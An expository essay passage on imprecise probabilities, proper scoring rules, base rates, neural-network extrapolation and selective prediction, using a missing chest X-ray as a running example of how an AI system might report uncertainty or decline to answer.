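3. Now list only the claim and its negation. By symmetry, the negation also has a lower probability of 0. A claim's upper probability is 1 minus the lower probability of its negation, so it is 1.

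Embedding is the principle to question. It gives black the same range in Wilcox's two-colour and ten-colour urns, so anyone who would rather bet on black in the two-colour urn must either reject embedding or say that the number of colours is evidence. Either response seems reasonable for urns and cars, which people know a good deal about. For "greeblic", it is harder to see how the length of a list could be evidence.

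Dempster–Shafer theory can also represent missing evidence. It assigns one number to how strongly the evidence supports a claim and another to how strongly it supports the negation, and the two need not add up to 1. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that a radiologist is reliable, and the radiologist reports pneumonia. If an unreliable report tells you nothing, your degree of belief in pneumonia is 0.8, your degree of belief in its absence is 0, and the remaining 0.2 is uncommitted, so the range for pneumonia is 0.8 to 1. With no scan and no report, both degrees of belief are 0 and the range is 0 to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, degrees of belief of this kind always match the lower probabilities of some set of probability functions. The theory adds a rule for combining separate bodies of evidence.

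### Evidence can't narrow a vacuous range

Suppose you start with "0 to 1" for whether a patient is ill, and the patient then tests positive. The test is correct 95% of the time for ill patients and 95% of the time for healthy ones. A committee member who began with a credence of x that the patient is ill now has a credence of

0.95x / (0.95x + 0.05(1 − x)).

A member who began at 1/2 moves to 95%, and one who began at 1 in 1,000 moves to about 2%, but members who began at 0 or 1 don't move. Because the updated credence varies continuously with the starting one, the members' credences still cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Even a hundred positive results wouldn't narrow that range. Removing the members at exactly 0 and 1 wouldn't narrow it either, because others are as close to 0 and 1 as you like.

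This problem, called belief inertia, is serious for anyone who treats "0 to 1" as a belief to update. Walley accepted it, regarding vacuous probabilities as trivial models of a trivial state, and recommended starting with nearly vacuous ones instead.

His best-known proposal of this kind is the imprecise Dirichlet model. For a coin, each committee member starts out as if they had already seen s tosses, of which a fraction t were heads. All the members share the same s, while t takes every value between 0 and 1. After h heads in n real tosses, a member's probability for heads on the next toss is

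(h + st) / (n + s).

Before any tosses this is t, so the range is 0 to 1. With s = 2, after 3 heads in 4 tosses it is (3 + 2t)/6, which runs from 3/6 to 5/6. After 300 heads in 400 tosses it runs from 74.6% to 75.1%. The width is s/(n + s), so in this model the range does narrow as the weight of evidence grows.

But the range depends on s, which someone has to choose. With s = 1, the same 3 heads in 4 tosses give a range from 3/5 to 4/5. Also, as Piatti and colleagues note, the model is vacuous about the next toss but not about every question involving the coin. With s = 2, for example, before the first toss every member of the set gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the first two tosses will match. For a fair coin, that probability is 1/2.

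The main result of Piatti and colleagues is more damaging. With this model, you learn nothing if every observation could be a mistake. Suppose you estimate how common a disease is using a test that very occasionally gives a false positive or a false negative. If you start from the model's set of priors and allow for these errors, your range for the probability that the next person is ill remains 0 to 1, however many people you test. For any number of positive results, the set includes priors that make illness so improbable that errors remain the better explanation. If false positives were impossible, a single positive result would rule out that explanation, and the bottom of the range would rise above 0. Making both kinds of error rarer doesn't help, as long as both remain possible. Since nearly all real observations can be wrong, Piatti and colleagues doubt that anyone can use this kind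 of near-ignorance in practice.

The remaining way to avoid inertia is to exclude extreme members from the start, or to drop members that assigned a very low probability to what then happened. Either works, but someone has to choose the cut-off. Vallinder thinks this undermines a main argument for ranges. Joyce wants the set to contain every credence the evidence allows, so that nobody has to pick a number arbitrarily. Vallinder argues that following this rule strictly leads to inertia in almost all your beliefs, while relaxing it makes your starting set largely a personal choice. Defenders of single numbers were already willing to make such a choice. A range with personally chosen limits may still be less arbitrary than a single number, but the advantage is much smaller than Joyce hoped.

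### More information can widen a range

Roger White uses his painted coin to defend a credence of 1/2, but it also works as an objection to ranges. The heads side of a fair coin carries the true label, "p" or "not p", and the tails side carries the false one. You can't see which side is which. Your range for p is 0 to 1 because you know nothing about it, but your probability for heads is exactly 1/2 because you know the coin is fair. The coin lands with "p" face up.

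1. Take a committee member with a credence of x in p. "p" lands face up either if p is true and the coin lands heads, or if p is false and it lands tails.
2. These have probabilities of x/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1/2.
3. Once "p" is showing, the member's credence in heads is x/2 divided by 1/2, which is x.
4. The members' values of x cover everything from 0 to 1. So your probability for heads has gone from exactly 1/2 to a range of 0 to 1.

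If "not p" had landed face up, each member's credence in heads would have become 1 − x, and the range would again be 0 to 1. Statisticians call this widening "dilation". White finds it absurd to say 1/2 before the flip when you already know you will say "0 to 1" after it, whichever label you see.

Defenders answer that the label is informative to most of the committee. A member who is 90% confident of p should become 90% confident of heads on seeing "p", and a member who doubts p should come to doubt heads. Both are updating correctly, and neither expects the label to shift their confidence in a particular direction. A member whose confidence in p is x will have confidence x in heads after "p" and 1 − x after "not p", which average to the original 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the committee's final states after the two labels differ even though their ranges match,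 since a member who is confident of heads after "p" would have been confident of tails after "not p".

Dilation can still do harm, even though this explains where it comes from. Imagine a cautious person who values each bet by its worst expected payoff across the committee. Before looking at the label, they would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin landed heads. After looking, they would pay nothing. They may therefore prefer not to look, even though the information is free. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation for someone with precise credences. Bradley and Steele have shown that part of this result also holds for ranges.

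### Turning down a sure gain

Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that people who give probabilities as ranges can make bad sequences of decisions, for example when someone offers them two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose 10 | win 15 |
| Bet B | win 15 | lose 10 |
| Both bets | win 5 | win 5 |

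If your probability for heads runs from 0 to 1, the expected value of bet A runs from 15 down to −10. Turning it down is worth 0, so some committee members want to accept and others want to refuse, and you may do either. The same is true of bet B, so you may refuse both, even though taking both would have earned you 5 for certain. Someone with a precise credence would accept at least one of them, because bet A has a positive expected value whenever the probability of heads is below 0.6, and bet B whenever it's above 0.4.

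Elga originally claimed that every reasonable decision rule for ranges allows refusing both bets. Chandler, and separately Sahlin and Weirich, pointed out a rule that forbids it, and Elga accepted this in a published correction. Bradley and Steele object that this rule gives strange advice in other cases, and they would rather allow people to refuse both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with them that the argument would prove too much, because anyone who can't rank two very different goods, such as two careers, can also pass up an improvement through a series of separate choices.

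Elga's example shows a drawback of giving a range, though a milder one than that of saying 50% to every question. The person who bought three tickets on the colour of a car was certain to lose 50 cents, whereas the person who refuses both of Elga's bets neither gains nor loses anything.

### Can a scoring rule reward an honest range?

Proper scoring rules give forecasters a reason to state their actual credences. Developers who want an AI system to report ranges will want a rule that does the same for ranges, but the obvious candidates don't work. Suppose the penalty for a single number is again its squared distance from the truth. If you applied this penalty to the point in the range nearest the truth, "0 to 1" would never be penalized, and everyone would report it. If you used the furthest point, the penalty would always be 1 for "0 to 1" but only 0.25 for "50%", so a forecaster with no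 information would do better to say 50%. If you used the midpoint, both reports would receive the same penalty.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that the problem is general. They require that a forecaster with a given range expect to score at least as well by reporting it as by reporting anything else, under every probability in the range. They conclude that only rules that give every report the same score meet this condition. Comparing the reports "0 to 1" and "30%" for rain tomorrow shows why.

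1. A forecaster whose honest report is "0 to 1" has every probability in their set. So "0 to 1" must have at least as high an expected score as "30%", whatever the chance of rain.
2. A forecaster whose credence is exactly 30% must do at least as well by saying "30%" as by saying "0 to 1". So if the chance of rain is 30%, the two expected scores are equal.
3. If you plot a report's expected score against the chance of rain, you get a straight line. The line for "0 to 1" never goes below the line for "30%", and they meet at 30%, which is not at either end. Two such lines must coincide, so the two reports get the same score if it rains and the same score if it doesn't.

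The same steps work for any other number strictly between 0 and 1. A forecaster therefore has no reason to state their actual credence, whether it is a precise number or a range.

Singh and colleagues summarise related results that other researchers had proved. Seidenfeld and colleagues (2012) found that a rule for ranges must either weaken the incentive to be honest or let more precise forecasts beat some imprecise ones whatever happens. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2015) pointed out that such compromises can reward false precision. Schoenfield (2017) showed that any continuous rule either is trivial or fails to ensure calibration in some natural situations. The philosopher Jason Konek is less troubled, concluding that rules for ranges were never going to behave like rules for single numbers.

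Singh and colleagues trace the impossibility to indecision. A forecaster with a range has to choose among reports, much as you chose among Elga's bets, but which report is best depends on which probability in the range is used. Their solution includes the person who will use the forecast. For example, the organiser of an outdoor concert might have to decide how much to spend on rain cover, and pay the forecaster a share of the profits. If the forecaster reports a range, the organiser needs a way to combine the probabilities in it, such as averaging them or planning for the worst.

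It isn't enough for the organiser to announce the method in advance. If the forecaster's range is 5–20% and the organiser is going to use the average of the two ends, the forecaster can just say 12.5% and earn the same amount. Singh and colleagues prove that announcing any method that respects the committee's unanimous preferences leaves a gap of this kind. So the organiser instead discloses a probability distribution over methods, and draws one after the report is in. For example, the organiser might pick a random weight w between 0 and 1 and act on the probability

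w × (lower end) + (1 − w) × (upper end).

The forecaster can't tell which point in the range will count, so they have a reason to get both ends right. Singh and colleagues prove that reporting the range honestly is then strictly better for the forecaster than any other report, as long as every weight is possible and the organiser has a different best action for each probability.

The incentive grows with the width of the range. With the squared penalty and all weights equally likely, a forecaster whose honest range is 0–100% expects to lose an extra 1/12, or about 0.083, by saying 50%. For a forecaster whose honest range is 5–20%, the expected extra loss from saying 12.5% is only about 0.002.

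The proof also assumes that forecasters judge their own prospects by whichever method the organiser draws. A forecaster who always settles disagreements by taking the midpoint would still do best to report the midpoint alone. This matters for language models because training rewards them according to actual outcomes across many questions. If 10% of the missing scans in the training data show pneumonia, reporting a flat 10% gives the lowest average penalty, even with random weights. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work, and it's not obvious that their rule would teach a model to give ranges.

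### What a range like 5–20% adds

Someone who gives a probability of 5–20% that a missing X-ray shows pneumonia is making a substantive claim, that pneumonia is at least four times as likely to be absent as present. They should be willing to pay up to 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the scan shows pneumonia, and to sell such a ticket for 20 cents or more. Someone whose range is 0–100% would pay nothing for the ticket and would sell it only for the full dollar.

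Unlike "0 to 1", the narrower range can also prove wrong. If someone gives 5–20% for a thousand missing scans and 400 of them turn out to show pneumonia, the range was too low.

The narrower range can also change when evidence arrives. A positive result on the 95% accurate test raises 5–20% to about 50–83% but leaves "0 to 1" unchanged. This is a strong reason for an AI system that may receive the scan in the user's next message not to treat "0 to 1" as what it actually believes. The system can still use "0 to 1" to tell the user that it received nothing, as long as it starts from a more informed estimate when it interprets the scan.

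A range like 5–20% needs evidence. Sometimes the evidence limits the answer without settling it. If 60% of a clinic's patients have a cough and 70% have a fever, the share with both must be between 30% and 60%, and any single figure would be a guess about how often the two symptoms occur together. Or the system might know that 5% of scans like the user's show pneumonia at one hospital and 20% at another, without knowing which hospital the user's scan came from. If it also knew that the two hospitals send equal numbers of these scans, it could give a single figure of 12.5%.

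## Giving the base rate

If a system has to answer questions about many missing X-rays with the same number each time, and is graded by a proper scoring rule, its best answer is the base rate, which is 10% in the running example. The best-known proper scoring rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to stop forecasters at the US Weather Bureau from "playing the system", which meant choosing forecasts to suit the scoring method instead of stating what they expected.

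### The Brier score

The Brier score takes the squared distance between each report and the truth, the penalty used in the previous two sections, and averages it over many questions, so lower is better. (Brier also added the penalty for "no", which doubles every figure.)

Suppose the system reports r for every missing scan, and a fraction b of the scans show pneumonia. It pays (1 − r)² on those scans and r² on the rest, so its average penalty is

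b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = r² − 2br + b = (r − b)² + b(1 − b).

The system can't change b(1 − b), because that part doesn't depend on r. The other part, (r − b)², is zero only when r equals b. The same algebra shows why the score is proper. If b is the forecaster's own credence, the formula gives their expected penalty, which is lowest when they report that credence.

With b = 0.1, the possible reports do as follows.

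| Report | (r − b)² | b(1 − b) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Inventing findings leads to a higher average penalty than reporting the base rate, even if the system invents them at a realistic rate. If it reports pneumonia with certainty for a random 10% of missing scans and rules it out for the others, it is wrong about 18% of the time, so its average penalty is 0.18, twice what it would be for reporting a 10% chance for every scan.

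Ruling out pneumonia every time raises the average penalty by only 0.01 compared with giving the base rate, which may seem too lenient. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is harsher. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability given to the true answer, so a system that says 0% receives an infinite penalty the first time a scan shows pneumonia. The average penalty is 0.47 bits for giving the base rate of 10% and 1 bit for always saying 50%.

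Brier recommended that forecasters with no skill give the long-run frequency of rain instead of always predicting the more common outcome. If it rains on three of ten occasions, a constant forecast of 30% scores 0.21 on the scale used here. Forecasters can't know that frequency in advance, but one who relied on an older figure of 20% would do almost as well, scoring 0.22.

### The case for 50% when the base rate is unknown

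As in the accuracy argument for equal credences, a report of 50% receives a penalty of 0.25 whatever the answer, so its average penalty is 0.25 whatever the base rate b. A report of 10% has an average penalty of 0.01 + 0.8b, which would reach 0.81 if every scan showed pneumonia. Statisticians call 50% the minimax report because it has the smallest worst-case penalty.

This is a sensible way to choose if an opponent is picking the questions, or if the system has no information about b. But even a rough idea of b is enough to do better. Reporting 10% beats reporting 50% whenever the true rate is below 30%, the midpoint between them. If the system can only narrow the rate to between 5% and 20%, the minimax report is 20%, with a penalty of at most 0.16. A cautious forecaster with a range should report the point in it nearest to 50%, which is 50% itself only if the range includes it.

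The guarantee is also less attractive when several questions are about the same thing. Suppose a car has one of ten colours, and a user asks about each colour in turn. If the system answers 50% every time, its total penalty is 2.5. If it answers 10% every time, its penalty is 0.81 for the true colour and 0.01 for each of the other nine, or 0.90 in total. Answering 10% is better whatever colour the car is, so the system could choose it without knowing how common any colour is.

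### Perfect calibration without information

The meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). To calculate them, put all the questions that received the same report into one group. If group k contains nₖ of the N questions, the system reported rₖ for them, and a fraction oₖ turned out to be "yes", then

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(rₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

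The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero if the reports match the frequencies. The second is the resolution, which measures how well the reports separate cases with different frequencies. It is subtracted because resolution improves the score. The last term, b(1 − b), is the difficulty of the questions, which is greatest when half the answers are yes.

Suppose 1,000 scans include 100 with pneumonia. Two systems flag the same 200 scans as suspicious, and 80 of those show pneumonia. The remaining 800 include the other 20 cases. The careful system assigns a 40% probability of pneumonia to each flagged scan and 2.5% to each of the others, while the overconfident system assigns 80% and 0%.

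| System | Calibration error | Resolution | Difficulty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Always says 50% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Careful reader | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| Overconfident reader | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Like the forecaster who says 30% every morning, the system that always says 10% is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its answers to decide which patients to examine first. The overconfident reader gets a worse score but is much more useful for that purpose. It is also easy to correct, since anyone with records of its past answers can replace its 80% with 40% and its 0% with 2.5%. The forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that such statistical corrections can always fix calibration but can't improve resolution, so they can't help a system that gives every patient the same answer distinguish between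 patients.

A developer who measures only calibration could therefore give a perfect score to a system that never opens a scan. One remedy is to measure skill, which the World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines as accuracy relative to an unskilled forecast, such as the long-run frequency. The careful reader's score of 0.0675 is 25% better than the base rate's score of 0.09, so its skill is 25%. Someone who always gives the base rate has zero skill, because their score equals the difficulty of the questions, as *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* explains.

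Even this measure can mislead if a test mixes questions with different base rates. Suppose half the questions are about pneumonia, which 10% of the scans show, and half are about an enlarged heart, which 50% show. A system that reports these two rates without looking at any scans has a Brier score of 0.17. Answering with the overall rate of 30% every time would score 0.21. The system therefore appears to have a skill of 19%, though it used only the name of the finding in each question. If skill were calculated separately for each finding, it would be zero. The Joint Working Group warns that pooling unlike cases can exaggerate skill in this way.

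### Which base rate?

A patient belongs to many classes, and the frequency of pneumonia differs between them. Suppose a user asks about the scan of a 72-year-old who is about to have a routine knee operation. Perhaps 25% of the scans users send of patients over 70 show pneumonia, compared with 2% of routine scans before surgery. Both figures could be correct, and the patient belongs to both classes. The rate among patients over 70 having routine scans before surgery could be between the two figures or outside them.

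Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This favours "over 70 and about to have surgery" if someone has counted enough such patients. If nobody has, his advice can't settle the choice between 25% and 2%, because neither class contains the other. The system also can't keep narrowing the class indefinitely, because the narrowest class contains only this patient, and its rate is either 0% or 100%, depending on the outcome the user is asking about.

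Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, although people often treat it as a problem only for those who define probabilities as frequencies. He argues that the other interpretations avoid it only by leaving unclear why probabilities should guide decisions. Someone who treats a 10% probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which frequencies to base it on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies this to medicine, where calling a probability about a patient a degree of belief leaves open which objective facts should constrain it.

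Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional on something. The patient then has one probability of pneumonia given their age, another given the planned operation, and so on, but no unconditional probability. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which one to act on. The proposal does suggest that an AI system should name the reference class whenever it gives a rate.

The problem is easier for a system that makes many predictions. Suppose one method gives thousands of patients a 25% chance and another gives the same patients 2%. Their records will show that at least one method is badly wrong about this group, and developers can correct it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently in this setting, though they can't solve it for an individual.

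When the scan is missing, the system also has to consider where the question came from. In the balanced test by Lotfinia and colleagues, each finding was present in half of the scans chosen for it. If a system knew that one of those findings appears in 10% of scans in ordinary practice and reported 10% throughout, its average penalty on that finding would be 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. Reporting 50% would have reduced the penalty to 0.25. The correct rate for patients can therefore be a poor guess in a test, and the system may not know whether it is being tested.

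### When a base rate counts as evidence

Someone who says 10% is no longer reporting ignorance, and the figure can be wrong, as can a range of 5–20%. The starting figure also affects what they should conclude from later evidence. After a positive result on the 95% accurate test from the previous section, someone who started at 10% should move to 68%, while someone who started at 50% should move to 95%. If the true rate is 10%, starting at 50% makes the result look far more conclusive than it is.

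A base rate is evidence about a particular case only if the rate has a reasonable basis and the case is typical of its class. If the user mentions three days of fever, the rate for all scans is no longer the right one. A language model's estimate of a rate may also be distorted, because people write more about unusual cases than ordinary ones. For example, medical journals can publish many articles about a disease that doctors very rarely see.

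The AI should also give a base rate only for something that exists. It may know what share of real companies have more than 10 employees, but if it gives that share for a company the user invented, it implies that the company is real. A question about "greeblic bloxors", a made-up term, is worse still, because there is no class of similar things from which to calculate a base rate.

### What neural networks do with unfamiliar inputs

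A neural network classifier gives a probability for each category, whatever input it receives. Researchers have studied what happens to those probabilities when an input is nothing like the training data, and their results once seemed to conflict. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network becomes almost certain about some inputs it has no basis for judging. ReLU networks use units that output zero when their total input is negative and pass on positive values unchanged. The proof works as follows:

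1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, the score for each category is a linear function of the input.
2. If you multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. The scores then change at steady rates. Unless two categories have identical rates, the gap between the leading category and the others keeps growing for almost every starting input.
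4. The network turns these gaps into probabilities with an exponential function. With two categories and a gap of g, the leading one gets 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). This is 73% for a gap of 1 and 99.995% for a gap of 10.

Multiplying an image this way soon makes it brighter than any real image can be, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to ordinary pictures. But Hein and colleagues also tested noise images within the normal brightness range. A network trained to sort photographs into ten equally common categories gave its top category an average confidence of 82.5% on noise, compared with 94.9% on real photographs. Since noise contains no information about the category, the network's confidence should have been 10%.

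Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a more encouraging pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They tested networks on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred faces or sketches instead of photographs. Across eight datasets, the predictions moved towards a constant close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that answer is the frequency of each category in the training data, so these networks were roughly predicting the base rate.

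Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through a network. Each layer responds strongly to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on constants learned in training. In the networks they examined, those constants alone produced something close to the best guess possible without seeing the input.

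The drift had exceptions. Predictions moved further from the constant on images that the researchers had altered to cause errors. They also did so when a network estimated age from photographs of faces with speckled noise added. The network gave higher ages as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles.

Hein and colleagues' results are compatible with this kind of drift, since confidence was lower on noise than on photographs, though it fell only a small part of the way to 10%. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference partly to the type of network. Networks that predict an unlimited quantity can produce ever larger errors, while classifiers can't because their probabilities must add up to 1. However, a classifier can still put nearly all of that total on one category, as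 it does in the theorem.

A later paper, *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025), examines layer normalization, a step common in current models that rescales the signals inside a network. Without this step, the average prediction of an idealised, infinitely wide network can grow without limit. The paper proves that a single such step keeps that prediction within a fixed limit, however strange the input, though the prediction may still be confident and wrong.

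*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies models that predict from a table of examples supplied with the question. If a new case is so far from the examples that the model gives them all about equal attention, its prediction approaches the same constant for every such case. The model is then only as accurate on those cases as a fixed guess.

Language models can also have a default of this kind. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) showed this by giving Llama 2 7B further training on multiple-choice questions, some of which were beyond its knowledge. When the correct answers to those unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model's probabilities on new unfamiliar questions approached 25% for each option. When half the correct answers were B and half were C, the probabilities for B and C approached 50%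 each.

A default like this reflects the base rate in the training set, which may be a poor guide to the rate in the world. A pneumonia classifier trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients will probably drift towards 50%, even if only 10% of a clinic's scans show pneumonia. Rocha and colleagues consider a plausible constant more dangerous in some ways than a wild error, because it arouses less suspicion. A missing scan also differs from a strange one. When the scan is missing, the chatbot receives only an ordinary sentence, which may be familiar from its training, so it may not fall back on any default.

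### What to say along with a base rate

A user who asks about an attached X-ray and gets the reply "10%" will take it as a reading of the scan. The number can mislead them even if it is the best estimate available. An honest answer has to begin by telling the user that no image arrived. It should also state which group of patients the base rate comes from, because the user may know something that puts this patient in a different group.

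The user also needs to know where the rate comes from and how rough it is. A count from the clinic's own records deserves more trust than an approximate figure from the model's training. If the rate varies between hospitals, the system could also give the range. A good reply might be: "No image came through. Roughly 10% of chest X-rays sent with this question show pneumonia, though the rate varies from about 5% to 20% between hospitals. These figures aren't based on your scan, so could you try sending it again?"

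The system has no base rate to give if it can't name a reference class, or if its only basis for the rate is that the number sounds about right. Calling its guess a base rate would make the guess look better supported than it is.

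## Declining to answer

A system that has no base rate to give can decline to answer. Declining may be sensible even when it has one. If a user can resend a missing scan, for example, telling them it's missing is probably more useful than giving them the 10% base rate. Researchers call it selective prediction when a system uses a rule to decide which questions to answer and which to abstain on. Abstaining here means only giving no answer at all.

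### When an answer is worth the risk

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule of this kind in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In Chow's model, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes it, wrong answers and refusals each carry a penalty, and the aim is to minimize the expected penalty. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer and d for a refusal. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is less than d, which means when p is greater than 1 − d. If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as a refusal, d is 0.1, and the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

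For a reader who has no idea whether "kichwa" means head or tail, p is 1/2. That reader should decline if a wrong answer is more than twice as bad as declining. With ten equally likely meanings, p falls to 1/10, and guessing makes sense only if declining is more than 90% as bad as a wrong answer.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system with two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers question x and 0 if it declines, and let ℓ(x) be 1 if its answer would be wrong and 0 if it would be right. Then

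coverage = E[g(x)] and risk = E[ℓ(x)g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where E is the average over all questions.

Suppose a well-calibrated system examines 1,000 chest X-rays for pneumonia. Its confidence in its answer is 99% for 600 of them, 95% for 200, 80% for 150 and 60% for the last 50. Its results depend on the minimum confidence required for it to answer.

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk | Right answers withheld |
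|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 66 | 6.6% | 0 |
| 80% | 95% | 46 | 4.8% | 30 |
| 95% | 80% | 16 | 2.0% | 150 |
| 99% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 340 |

A system that declines to answer when its confidence is low gives fewer wrong answers but also withholds some right ones, which El-Yaniv and Wiener call the risk–coverage trade-off. The trade-off gets steadily worse as the system becomes more cautious. Raising the minimum confidence for answering from 60% to 80% withholds 30 right answers and prevents 20 wrong ones, while raising it from 95% to 99% withholds 190 right answers and prevents only 10 wrong ones.

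As *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains, developers can fix the risk they will tolerate and have the system answer as many questions as possible, or fix the coverage they want and make the risk as low as possible. A hospital that tolerates a 2% risk would get 80% coverage from this system. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a sample of questions with known answers to choose when to decline, so that the risk is very likely to stay below a target. The guarantee covers only questions like those in the sample, so if every question in the sample came with a scan, it does not cover questions with missing scans.

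*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities to give the best trade-off, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. Separate thresholds could help if, for example, a system's 90% confidence is reliable for clear lungs but much too high for pneumonia.

### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the researchers trace such answers to two stages of training.

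In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It can also be used to judge statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging a mix of half valid statements and half errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't judge one it has never seen, and it will state some false ones. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is Alan Turing's estimate of how much the data leaves out.

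The proof applies to models whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in their training text, which is what pretraining is designed to produce. It doesn't show that every model must make false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could look up answers in a fixed list, do sums on a calculator and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would never give a made-up answer, though it would be bad at predicting text.

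Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the tests that developers use to compare models mostly discourage it. They typically give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it has a higher expected score than declining.

A penalty for mistakes changes the incentive to guess. If a model has no idea which of four options is right, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so without a penalty it gains 0.25 points on average. With a penalty of 1/3 of a point, the guess gains 0.25 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0, the same as declining. With a penalty of a full point, it loses 0.5 points on average.

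Kalai and colleagues choose the penalty to match a threshold t, which is how sure a model should be before it answers. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only then. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 requires 3, and a threshold of 0.9 requires 9. The rule is the same as Chow's, with d equal to 1 − t. For the system that examined 1,000 X-rays, the best minimum confidence in the table is 80% when the penalty is 3, with 904 right answers, 46 wrong ones and a score of 904 − 3 × 46 = 766. When the penalty is 9, the best is 95%, with a score of 640.

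Few tests use penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level questions) and SWE-bench (fixing problems in software). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model marks replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. But a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a model may still do better by guessing.

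### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the benchmarks that developers already use, and stating the penalty in each question. For example, a question might include an instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure, because a mistake loses 3 points. Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalties that candidates know about. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model that answers readily will do better under a light penalty, and one that often declines will do better under a heavy one. Stating the penalty allows a single model to do best under both by adjusting how readily it answers.

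In a follow-up, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. They also tried a simple precaution, in which a model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the precaution lowered every model's accuracy, and GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%. When the questions stated the scoring, it raised every model's score at all four penalties tested, which were 0, 1, 3 and 9. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

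Telling the models how they would be scored also helped without the precaution. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But all four models were still badly overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, their average scores without the precaution were negative, so they would have done better by declining every question.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also compares two smaller OpenAI models, one of which declines to answer far more often than the other. These are their results on SimpleQA when no scoring rule was stated.

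| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

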